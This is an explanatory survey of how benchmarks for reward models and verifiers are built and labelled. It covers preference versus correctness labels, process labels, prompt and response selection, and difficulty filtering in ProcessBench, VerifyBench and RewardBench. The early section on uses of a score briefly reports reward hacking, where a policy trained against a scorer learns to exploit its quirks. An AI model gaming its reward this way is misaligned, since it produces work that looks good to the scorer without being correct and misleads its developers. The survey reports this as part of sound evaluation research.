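# How benchmarks for reward models and verifiers are built and labelled

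## What reward models and verifiers do, and what a benchmark item contains

A language model samples its answers, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Developers who want to train the model or select its best answer need its output graded, usually in quantities too large for people to grade. Reward models and verifiers do that grading. A *reward model* gives a response a score, which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. A *verifier* is a program or model that judges whether a response, or a step of it, is correct. The categories overlap, because a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct is a verifier, and it is also a reward model when developers use that probability to train another model. "Scorer" can refer to either.

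A benchmark for scorers is a fixed set of test items. Each item holds a question, one or more responses to it, and a label that the benchmark's builders take to be right. The tester runs the scorer on every item and counts how often its output agrees with the label. The result matters because, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) write in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a system built on a reward model "is only as reliable as the reward model itself".

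### Two uses of a score

One use is reinforcement learning. The model being trained (the "policy") answers a question, the scorer gives the answer a number, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer repeats this over a large set of questions.

The other use, best-of-N sampling, does not change the weights. The developer samples N responses to one question, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write this as taking the index j that maximises the score rⱼ. If four responses score 0.2, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.3, the user gets the one that scored 1.1. The result depends only on which response scores highest, whereas in reinforcement learning the differences between scores can also affect how much each response changes the weights.

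Both uses search for responses that the scorer rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tested a verifier for school mathematics and found that accuracy rose as they sampled more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They attribute the fall to wide searches finding wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of a similar problem in training, where a policy optimised directly against a model that scores reasoning steps can learn to exploit that model's quirks without reasoning any better. This failure is known as reward hacking.

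### Origins

Learning from human preferences suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set out the procedure in three steps. People compared summaries of Reddit posts and picked the best one, the researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices, and they then optimised a summarising model against the reward model with PPO. Researchers later applied the method to dialogue. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the RewardBench benchmark, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as underlying both ChatGPT and Claude. According to the paper, researchers had until then tested reward models on validation data from earlier training projects, such as OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. Annotators disagreed so often on those sets that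 accuracy could not rise much above 60 to 70%.

Labels can be firmer in mathematics, where a solution's final answer can be checked. Cobbe and colleagues collected 8,500 school word problems (the dataset GSM8K), had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier on those marks. At test time the verifier chose among 100 new solutions. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Lightman and colleagues then paid people to label the individual steps of solutions to the harder problems of the MATH dataset, and released about 800,000 of these labels as PRM800K. Their reward model trained on step labels, choosing among solutions from a model built on GPT-4, reached 78.2% on 500 held-out problems. Its lead over a reward model trained on final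 answers widened as the number of solutions to choose from grew. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had compared the two kinds of training on school mathematics and found them about equally effective. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to the amount of step labelling in each project.

### Learning from preferences: the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model trained on preferences is typically a copy of a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. Write that number as R(q, r), for a question q and a response r. Training needs a link between two such numbers and a human choice, and the usual link is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

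P(r₁ preferred to r₂) = exp R(q, r₁) / [exp R(q, r₁) + exp R(q, r₂)]

Suppose the model gives one response a score of 2 and another a score of 1. Since exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 about 2.72, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scored response is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The training loss, log(1 + exp(R(q, rejected) − R(q, chosen))), compares this prediction with the annotator's recorded choice. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the response with score 2, and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. In the second case, training pushes the higher score down and the lower score up.

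Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A single score of 2 doesn't indicate whether a response is good or correct, and two reward models can have unrelated scales. Benchmarks for this kind of scorer therefore usually present responses in pairs or small groups and check only how the scorer ranks them.

### Learning from verifiable rewards

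When a question has a known answer, nobody has to compare responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verifier checks the policy's answer against a *reference answer*, which the developers take to be correct, and the verdict becomes the reward. The verifier can be a set of rules that extract the final answer and test whether it matches the reference or is symbolically equivalent to it, or it can be a second language model that compares the two answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used rules to prevent reward hacking, while those of Seed1.5-Thinking used a model in the hope of a more precise signal.

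Rule-based verifiers take little compute, but they can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. A plain text match, for example, rejects "sodium chloride" when the reference answer is "NaCl". Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in a paper on a different benchmark also called *VerifyBench*, give such errors as the main reason developers have turned to model-based verifiers. Those have other faults, including a tendency to accept wrong answers.

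Yan and colleagues write a reference-free scorer as R(q, r), a function of the question and the response, and a reference-based scorer as R(q, reference, r). A scorer that has the reference can often reach the right verdict by comparing the response's final answer with the reference answer, while one that doesn't has to work out whether the response is right.

### Outcome labels and process labels

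A label can apply to a whole response or its final answer (an *outcome label*) or to each step separately (a *process label*). *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the corresponding models as functions. An outcome reward model takes the question and the full solution and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. A *process reward model*, or PRM, takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and returns the probability that the next step is correct. Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step probabilities into one number, which Lightman and colleagues do by multiplying them. Four steps at 0.98 and one at 0.10 give a product of about 0.09, so a single doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score.

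The two labels can disagree, since a solution may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. This happens more often on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions with correct final answers, all written by open models of that year. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K (school arithmetic), 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH (the last two are sets of Olympiad-level problems). An outcome label is therefore a fair proxy for sound reasoning on school arithmetic but a poor one on Olympiad problems.

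Outcome labels remain popular because a program can produce them, while a step label usually needs a reader who follows the argument. Researchers are still looking for ways to do without that reader. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for correctly predicting whether a solution is right. The reasoning is that a model will predict better if it examines the solution's steps in its written thought, and so will learn to judge steps as a by-product. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a declared type. This requires steps with a formal structure, which ordinary mathematical prose lacks.

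### One problem as four items

Cobbe and colleagues print a problem that is short enough to write out in every format. Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad; how much does Jeff get? The answer is 80. One of their models wrote, in essence, the following:

- Step 0: Let x be Brad's share.
- Step 1: Jeff gets 4x.
- Step 2: 4x + x = 100.
- Step 3: 5x = 100.
- Step 4: x = 25.
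- Step 5: Jeff gets 25 × 4 = 100 dollars.

Another attempt set up the same equation, found x = 20 and answered 80. A benchmark builder could make any of four items from these two solutions.

| Item | What the scorer receives | Label | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | The question with each solution in turn | An annotator chose the solution ending in 80 | A higher score for the chosen solution |
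| Correct/incorrect pair | The question with each solution in turn | The solution ending in 80 is correct, the other is not | A higher score for the correct solution |
| Response with a reference answer | The question, the reference answer 80, the flawed solution | Incorrect | The verdict "incorrect" |
| Solution with its first wrong step marked | The question and the flawed solution, divided into steps | 4 | The number 4 |

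A scorer cannot tell the preference pair from the correct/incorrect pair, because it receives the same texts in both. The pairs differ in what the label is based on. A *preference label* records which response someone judged better, so if a hurried annotator had preferred the flawed solution, a scorer that did the arithmetic correctly would fail the item. A *correctness label* is based on the right answer, which here is that Jeff gets 80 dollars. RewardBench's mathematics items use correctness labels. Those of its successor do too, but Malik and colleagues give each item one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

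When an item has a reference answer, the scorer must judge a single response against it rather than rank several responses. If the scorer outputs a number, someone must set a threshold above which the response counts as correct. The flawed solution is easy to judge because 100 is clearly not 80. A response ending "Brad gets a fifth and Jeff the rest" would be harder to compare with 80.

The step-marked item follows the format of Zheng and colleagues, in which the scorer returns the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Cobbe and colleagues marked this solution only as incorrect; the label 4 comes from checking the division of 100 by 5, which gives 20, not 25. The format stops at the first error because later steps can be hard to label. Step 5 multiplies correctly but uses a wrong input, so two careful annotators could label it differently. Outcome and process labels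 can also disagree. If the model had made a second error and written 25 × 4 = 80, the final answer would be correct and an automatic check would pass the solution, but the first wrong step would still be step 4.

### What the scorer sees and what the annotator saw

The terms *reference-based* and *reference-free* describe the scorer's input, not how the labels were made. ProcessBench is reference-free because a scorer receives only the problem and the solution to be checked, but its annotators also had reference solutions and answers. Zheng and colleagues provided these to speed up the work and improve the labels, after finding that even annotators with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated over problems they were unsure how to solve. Lightman and colleagues gave their annotators the correct final answer, which could clear up a misunderstanding, but withheld reference solutions, which might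 have biased them towards one method. The model they trained received neither the answer nor a reference solution.

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, both sides see the reference answer. Each mathematics pair in RewardBench contains a reference solution and a faulty one written by a model. The scorer reads the reference as one of two unlabelled candidates, so this still counts as reference-free.

Yan and colleagues ran 12 language models as judges on their benchmark, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without, keeping the labels the same. Without the reference, 11 of the 12 lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points; Qwen3-32B, the best of them, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The exception was a very small model that scored about 44% either way, on a test where half the responses are correct and guessing would score 50%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a judge that can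 solve nearly all the questions unaided should lose less, so the drop may be smaller for current systems. But because the same model's score can change this much, scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the scorers had the same information.

Giving annotators more information than the scorer gets is a sensible way to label problems that few people could solve unaided, but it makes the labels depend on the references being right. In under 1% of cases, mostly Olympiad-level problems, the ProcessBench annotators found no error in a solution whose final answer contradicted the reference. Zheng and colleagues discarded those solutions, which keeps the benchmark consistent but doesn't settle whether the annotators or the references were wrong.

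## Generating and selecting the responses to be judged

Discarding solutions was the last selection Zheng and colleagues made for ProcessBench. They had already chosen the problems, the models that would attempt them and the attempts that annotators would read. Builders of other benchmarks make these choices in roughly the same order, and each choice affects what a score on the benchmark means.

### Choosing the prompts

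Existing test sets are the easiest source of prompts, because they usually come with reference answers. Zheng and colleagues took all their problems from four public test sets. The drawback is contamination, because language models are trained on web text, and a scorer's training data may include a problem and its answer. The scorer can then reject a wrong answer by recalling the right one, without following the argument, and its score will overstate how well it checks unfamiliar work.

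New problems reduce this risk for a while. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions held in 2024 or later, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also favours open-ended problems, which make up 78.5% of its samples, because remembering a final answer is little help in checking a proof. This should protect the benchmark for longer than the newness of the problems, since a model trained after 2025 may well have read them, and perhaps the official solutions too.

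Li and colleagues had subject experts pick questions by hand from university courses and academic competitions, about 1,000 each in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Reviewers with graduate training checked them twice for ambiguous, repetitive or overly simple questions. Every question also needed a clear reference answer. This requirement makes labelling practical but excludes questions on which experts would disagree, so a good score on the benchmark doesn't show how a verifier would handle them.

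Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentProcessBench*, which covers tool-using agents (models that act through search engines, command lines and other software), from 200 tasks, 50 from each of four established benchmarks. They converted each task description into a vector with a text-embedding model and chose tasks whose vectors lay far apart. This avoids near-duplicates but favours unusual tasks over common ones, so the average score does not estimate how well a scorer would do on everyday work.

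Malik and colleagues were concerned with a different overlap, between a reward model benchmark and the tests that developers later run on the trained policy. If a benchmark takes its mathematics prompts from MATH, and its builders report that high-scoring reward models also pick better answers on MATH, some of that correlation may come from the shared problems. A developer working on other problems couldn't rely on it. Malik and colleagues compared eight earlier evaluations (counting two halves of one benchmark separately) and found only one with previously unseen prompts.

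About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, are unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots and agreed to share. The team sorted these by hand and with automatic quality and topic classifiers, then used a decontamination toolkit to make sure that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. They then cut an initial set of about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. Such a check covers only the evaluations on its list. It also becomes less useful once the benchmark is public, because developers can then train on the prompts.

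### Which models write the responses

Next, the builder runs one or more models on the prompts to generate responses. The number of models varies widely between benchmarks, and the choice of models determines what kinds of mistakes a benchmark contains.

| Benchmark | Generators | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues | 22 models | 176,000 generated as raw material |
| RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues | 20 models, plus some human-written responses | Four per prompt in most domains, for 1,865 prompts in all |
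| ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues | 12 open models from the Qwen and LLaMA series | 3,400 kept |
| AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 | 1,000, five per task |
| Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 kept, for 80 problems |
| VerifyBench, Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 3,989, one per question |

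One model, QwQ-32B, wrote every response in Li and colleagues' benchmark, so the diversity they describe comes from the questions. The responses are long (4,553 tokens on average) and often express doubt partway through, and the model was instructed to put its final answer in a box. A verifier that handles this style well may do worse on a terse answer, or on one that gives its result in the middle of a paragraph, but the benchmark has no responses from other models to test this. Several of the judges that Li and colleagues tested belong to the same Qwen family as the generator. If models of one family tend to be lenient towards each other's mistakes, or especially good at spotting them, this design can't separate that effect from general skill.

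A large pool of generators can still have gaps. ProcessBench's 12 generators differ in size and ability, but they all come from two families of open models released in 2024 or earlier. Pandit and colleagues rate them "weak to medium" and argue that a verifier intended for frontier models needs to be tested on those models' mistakes, which can be subtler. At finding the first wrong step, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on their benchmark, Hard2Verify. Weaker verifiers failed on Hard2Verify mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

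Stronger generators can't be assumed to explain the whole drop, because Hard2Verify also has harder problems, far more proofs and a stricter standard, under which a step is wrong if it relies on an insufficiently justified claim. A study could isolate the effect of generator strength by giving the same problems to weak and strong generators and labelling both sets of solutions by one standard. Still, the drop shows that success on ProcessBench doesn't carry over to harder conditions. Hard2Verify will eventually face the same objection, since its three generators are models from 2025.

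Weak generators can also distort the labels. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in their pool, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks. For example, two agents might each take two good steps and then a bad one. If the first stops there, two of its three steps are correct (67%). If the second takes seven more steps that all depend on the mistake, the benchmark's labelling rule counts those as wrong too, so only two of its ten steps are correct (20%). Both agents did equally well up to the mistake, so adding more runs from a model that gives up early would raise the benchmark's share of correct steps without adding any better work.

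Benchmark builders also discard some responses before anyone labels them. Pandit and colleagues generated 240 solutions with three models on 80 problems, then kept 200 after removing degenerate outputs and solutions made up of a few long, dense steps. This makes the benchmark easier to annotate, but it leaves fewer of the badly organised solutions that a verifier would have to check in practice.

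### Pre-labelling and balancing

Without balancing, the proportion of correct responses depends on how good the generators are. QwQ-32B got 45% of Li and colleagues' questions right, which is close to half. A much stronger model would give mostly correct responses, leaving few that test whether a verifier can detect an error. Builders therefore often sort the responses automatically into correct and incorrect, and draw similar numbers of each.

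For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare each final answer with the reference answer. They then selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three sources. They also spread the selection across the models that generated them. Otherwise, most of the correct solutions might have come from the strongest models and most of the incorrect ones from the weakest, and a scorer could have done well by recognising a strong model's style.

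The set was no longer balanced after annotation, because many solutions reached the right answer through a faulty step. Although 1,700 solutions had correct final answers, only 1,179 had no errors, while 2,221 had at least one. On Omni-MATH, the counts were 241 and 759. An automatic pre-label can balance a set only on the property it checks, which here was the final answer, while the benchmark's labels concern the steps.

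Fan and colleagues kept all five models' runs of every task instead of balancing successes and failures, so the models can be compared on identical work. This left 472 successful runs and 528 unsuccessful ones. The total is nearly even, but success rates differed greatly between sources. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 161 of 250 runs succeeded, but on GAIA, where agents must research harder questions, only 83 of 250 did.

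Even a balanced benchmark can give a misleading picture of how a verifier will perform in use. For example, a verifier might accept 90% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones. On a benchmark with 500 of each, it accepts 450 correct and 50 incorrect responses, so 90% of the responses it accepts are correct. On a harder problem set where only 100 of 1,000 responses are correct, it accepts 90 correct and 90 incorrect responses, so half of the responses it accepts are wrong, although its error rates are the same. Developers therefore need separate error rates for correct and incorrect responses, along with an estimate of how often the policy is right.

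Automatic sorting also affects difficulty. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues asked two language models to judge each response independently and kept a label only if both agreed. This makes the labels more accurate, but it removes the responses on which the models disagree, which are probably the hardest to judge. For mathematics, the researchers used majority voting among responses to find prompts with one correct and three incorrect responses. They checked every item by hand because the most common answer can be wrong and programs that extract final answers are unreliable. Checking could not restore the prompts that voting had excluded, such as those that every generator answered correctly.

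Filtering by annotator agreement has a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution unless at least three of up to five annotators gave the same answer, which removed about 30%. The remaining solutions have more reliable labels and probably include fewer borderline cases than the original pool.

### Several wrong responses for each prompt

Early benchmarks mostly paired one better response with one worse one. With a single pair, a reward model can easily pick the better response for the wrong reason. The mathematics items in the first RewardBench paired a correct solution written by a human with an incorrect one by GPT-4. People tend to skip steps that a model would spell out, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes, in discussing criticism of these items, that the correct solutions consistently had fewer steps. A reward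 model that preferred short solutions could therefore have scored well without checking any mathematics.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, made this criticism and built an alternative called RewardMATH. It has 483 problems, each with one correct solution and nine incorrect ones from a range of models. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions, so they read more like the model-written incorrect ones. A reward model passes an item only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, which a random scorer would do 10% of the time.

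*AceMath* (2024), which used both benchmarks, reports accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics items but around 30% or lower on RewardMATH for most reward models. Part of this drop comes from requiring the model to win all nine comparisons. If it wins each one 95% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it wins all nine 0.95⁹ = 63% of the time. The comparisons are in fact linked, because they all use the same correct solution, and this would normally push the figure above 63%. The number of wrong solutions therefore can't alone explain a drop from 95% to 30%. A score of 30% implies that the model wins at most about 87% of single comparisons (since 0.875⁹ ≈ 0.30), which suggests that the new solutions are also harder to tell apart.

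The order of the models also changed. Kim and colleagues found that Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small reward model near the top on RewardBench, scored below the model that had come last there. Outside the GPT-4 family, most general language models asked to rate solutions one at a time scored close to zero because they gave correct and incorrect solutions the same rating. The strict rule counts a tie as a failure, even though the model has not preferred a wrong answer.

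The more important test was whether the new scores predicted how well a reward model works in use, since a harder benchmark is not automatically a better one. Kim and colleagues optimised policies against the reward models and compared the policies' results with the models' scores on both benchmarks. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the policies' results, while RewardBench scores showed almost no correlation. They also mixed correct and incorrect solutions from the two benchmarks, and concluded that matching the style of the solutions and comparing against several wrong ones both helped. This was the main early case for the format, but it covers only mathematics and the reward models of 2024. Kim and colleagues point out that mathematics is convenient for the format because wrong solutions are easy to collect where correctness is clear.

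Later work also supports the format. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) examined how the design of a test set affects the link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. According to the study's conference slides, a builder with a fixed budget gains more by adding responses to existing prompts than by adding prompts. The extra responses presumably need to be wrong in different ways, since nine responses with the same mistake would provide little more information than one.

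### Filtering for difficulty: VerifyBench-Hard

A builder can also look for difficult items by running existing scorers on a large pool and keeping the items that are hard for them to score. Yan and colleagues did this for VerifyBench-Hard, a companion to their main benchmark. They began with about 1.45 million model responses to questions with reference answers. Five language models judged whether each response was correct, and Yan and colleagues kept only the responses on which the models split three to two, in either direction. They sent 2,000 of these to human annotators and kept 1,000 for the finished set, which has unequal numbers of correct and incorrect responses.

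This rule largely fixes how well the five judges can do. Consider a single item, on which three judges gave one verdict and two gave the other. If the human label agrees with the majority, three of the five judges were right, and their mean accuracy on the item is 60%. If it agrees with the minority, two were right, and the mean is 40%. No other result is possible. Write m for the share of items on which the majority was right. Over the whole set,

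mean accuracy = 0.6m + 0.4(1 − m) = 0.4 + 0.2m

which is 40% when the majority is always wrong and 60% when it is always right. It makes no difference which 1,000 items the annotators kept, or how they labelled them, because the limits hold for each item separately. They apply to the average of the five, however, and not to each judge. If the majority were always right and one judge always belonged to it, that judge would score 100% and the other four would average 50%.

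The published scores of the five judges on VerifyBench-Hard average about 60.6%, slightly above the 60% maximum that a three-to-two split allows, so the verdicts behind them can't all be the ones that Yan and colleagues used for selection. Running the judges again would be enough to explain the difference, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next. Suppose a judge is right about a certain response nine times out of ten but was wrong during selection. That mistake may have created the three-to-two split that put the item in the set, and the judge will probably get it right on a second run. A rerun can also turn lucky correct verdicts into wrong ones, but if the judges are right more often than not on these items, it will on balance raise their average.

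The selection rule makes VerifyBench-Hard harder for these five judges and mostly explains their low scores on it. Those scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often the judges would err in ordinary use, where they would agree on most responses. The rule does not limit a sixth model's score in the same way. That model might score 80% because it is a better judge, or partly because its weaknesses differ from those of the five, and a ranking of all six would not separate these explanations.

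The rule also excludes every response that all five judges misjudged. Those errors could be the most damaging in training, because adding a second or third judge from the group would not catch them. People would have to check a sample of the responses on which the judges agreed to find these errors.

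## Benchmarks without a reference answer: preference and correctness labels

The judges in VerifyBench-Hard could compare each response with a reference answer. Most reward models score responses without one, and benchmarks for them usually test whether they score the better response above the others. "Better" can mean that somebody preferred the response, or that it is correct and the others are wrong.

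### Where the two meanings conflict

A mathematics question in RewardBench 2 gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The triangle is acute, because every angle is below 90°, and scalene, because no two angles are equal. One model went through the angles in a neat list, stated that 80° is greater than 90°, and concluded that the triangle is obtuse. Suppose the competing response were just "Acute and scalene".

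A reader who knows what "obtuse" means will choose the short response. Someone who asked the question because they had forgotten may well prefer an orderly argument to three unexplained words. That choice would become the preference label, whereas a correctness label would go to the short response.

When both responses are correct, only a preference label can separate them. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair in which a user asked whether 1 + 1 makes 11. Both responses answered 2, but one treated 11 as a joke and the other explained the difference between adding numbers and joining digits. The recorded preference was for the explanation, but someone in a lighter mood could have chosen the joke without making a mistake.

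### Who chooses, and between what

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has a preference half and a correctness half. The preference half comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous, randomly chosen models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of these comparisons between 20 popular models, removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and sampled 16,038 pairs from the rest. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages, although 55% are in English.

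The person who asked each question also judged the two responses to it. Frick and colleagues chose this arrangement to avoid the biases that expert annotators or model judges might introduce. The drawback is that only one person judged each pair, so the data can't show how often a second user would have agreed.

This matters for reading the scores. Suppose that on every pair 70% of users would favour one response and 30% the other, and that a reward model picks the majority's choice on a share *a* of the pairs. If its mistakes have nothing to do with which users happened to vote, its expected accuracy is

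0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

A perfect predictor of the majority would score only 70%. A model that predicted the majority correctly 90% of the time would score 66%, and one that did so 80% of the time would score 62%, so disagreement among users would shrink a ten-point difference to four. In 2024, the highest-scoring trained reward model on the preference half of PPE, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the votes. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, agreed with 67.7%, and a combination of several judges agreed with 68.6%. These scores may be close to the highest possible or well below it, and single votes aren't enough to tell which.

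Frick and colleagues left tied votes out of their accuracy calculation. This is common practice because a tied pair has no preferred response for a reward model to identify, but it can remove a lot of data. Cao and colleagues collected 4,000 pairs from each of three older datasets in which human raters could call a tie, and excluded between 22% and 29% of them as ties. Accuracy on the remaining pairs covers only comparisons in which people saw a difference. It doesn't show whether a reward model would give tied responses similar scores or score one much higher, which would push a policy towards that response in training.

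A language model can also choose the preferred response. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *RMB* to cover a wider range of situations than earlier benchmarks. It includes over 49 real-world scenarios, with some items in pairs and others in larger groups. According to Malik and colleagues, the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and a model judge determined which responses count as preferred. This is a cheap way to label many scenarios, but it changes what the score measures, because a reward model does well by agreeing with another model. If the judge favours confident prose, a reward model with the same bias will score higher.

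*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines model and human judgements of long reports, mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, written by systems that search the web. Few people can compare such reports quickly, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored them first, using rubrics (lists of criteria) from two existing sets of research tasks. Liu and colleagues then formed groups of two, three or four reports on the same task. They kept groups whose scores were fairly close and whose reports were within 10% of each other in length, so that a preference for long reports would not help a scorer.

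Three annotators, each with a doctorate or studying for one, then ranked every group independently by the same rubrics. Their rankings agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Liu and colleagues dropped groups on which the annotators still could not reach a consensus, reasoning that each report might have its own advantages. They also dropped groups on which the annotators and the models disagreed completely. As with ProcessBench, dropping disputed cases probably left out some of the hardest comparisons. The final benchmark has 331 groups: 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets.

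One published case shows how much a rubric can determine the label. The task was to compare reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, as ways of improving small language models. The rubric had nine items with a total weight of 18. The preferred report covered items worth 10 and the other covered items worth 6, for scores of 0.56 and 0.33. Much of the weight was on reasons why distillation works better. Without having seen the rubric, all three model judges whose errors Liu and colleagues examined chose the other report, which had more recent sources and concrete experimental results.

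Liu and colleagues class this as a failure to assess the right things, and found it in 63.5% of the 52 wrong judgements they analysed by hand. Another reading is that the judges had different priorities, and that a researcher who wanted recent evidence would have agreed with them. Some other errors were plain mistakes, as when one judge dismissed a real box-office figure as fabricated after confusing a Chinese unit for 100 million with a billion. A benchmark that counts both kinds of error together can't show how much a scorer would improve with better knowledge or how much it would improve if told the criteria.

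Among the models that Liu and colleagues tested, general language models did better than trained reward models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 78.9%, while the best trained reward model averaged 63.8%. Flash may have benefited from judging reports similarly to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model in the same family that scored many of the reports during labelling. GPT-4.1 had the best result on pairs, 91.9%, but it had also been used to score some reports at an early stage. Liu and colleagues point out that they tested neither of the two main labelling models and that people checked every label. These measures reduce any advantage for models from the same families as the labelling models, but don't rule it out.

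### For and against preference labels

Many requests, such as those for a wedding speech, a gentler version of an email or an exercise plan, have no right answer. The only test of a response to them is whether the people it is for would choose it, so a benchmark restricted to checkable answers would leave them out. Preference votes also come from real use, including odd and badly worded prompts, and sites such as Chatbot Arena keep collecting new votes. Frick and colleagues note that they could repeat the collection at any time, which would update the set of models and reduce the damage if the old pairs had leaked into training data.

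Raters often disagree because they have different priorities. Cao and colleagues asked seven people to judge 21 pairs of responses, chosen because model judges disagreed about them. Any two raters agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time, not far above chance, but they agreed 92.8% of the time on particular qualities, such as which response was more detailed. The study is small and used only contested cases, so the figures don't apply to ordinary prompts. But they show that people can agree on how two responses differ and still prefer different ones.

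Cao and colleagues found a similar result in a larger experiment, in which 21 model judges compared responses on 87 qualities. They excluded two judges from part of the analysis because the order of the responses strongly affected their choices. The remaining 19 split 8 to 11 over which of two responses to a request for a home workout was better. All 19 found the second response more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent view on insight found the first more insightful.

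The researchers then tested whether a judge's priorities could explain its disagreements with a benchmark. They kept each judge's comparisons of the individual qualities but fitted new weights to the benchmark's labels, which might, for example, make conciseness count for more and detail for less. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs held back from the fitting, and every judge improved. Some of the disagreements therefore arose because the judges weighed the qualities differently from whoever made the labels. A developer whose users share a judge's original priorities would have no reason to count those disagreements as errors.

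Some disagreements between judges, however, are about facts rather than taste. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. A preference label on a factual question may therefore hide a mistake that someone could have caught by checking.

The other common worry is that votes reward style, because a person who can't verify an answer has little to go on except its presentation. The evidence from PPE is indirect. Frick and colleagues trained several policies, had Chatbot Arena users compare them, and then repeated their analysis with user scores statistically adjusted for response style. PPE's preference half predicted the adjusted scores less well than the original ones, while its correctness half did equally well on both. The drop fits the idea that votes partly reward style,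 but it was small.

Frick and colleagues hope to limit the effect of individual quirks by using thousands of voters. A large sample helps with random differences, because one user's liking for long answers offsets another's liking for short ones, but it can't remove a bias that most voters share. If most voters reliably prefer a bulleted list to a correct sentence, more votes will only measure that preference more precisely.

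### Correctness labels before RewardBench 2

RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Many of its chat pairs came from existing comparisons of chatbots, and the builders checked the labels by hand. Other pairs match working code with buggy code, or a proper refusal with a harmful answer.

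Preference labels depend more on the reader than correctness labels do. A program with a bug is wrong for everyone, but readers can disagree about which of two correct explanations is better. For example, one RewardBench prompt is about why a second batch of pancakes browns faster than the first. The shorter response gives only one reason, that the pan is already hot, while the longer one also mentions leftover batter or oil and the type of pan. The benchmark labels the longer response as better, although someone who is busy cooking might prefer the shorter one.

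Frick and colleagues wanted labels for the second half of PPE that style could not affect. They took questions from five established tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Four models each answered a sample of the questions 32 times, and each test's checker marked every answer right or wrong. The set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses. Frick and colleagues treat the marks as preferences because they assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

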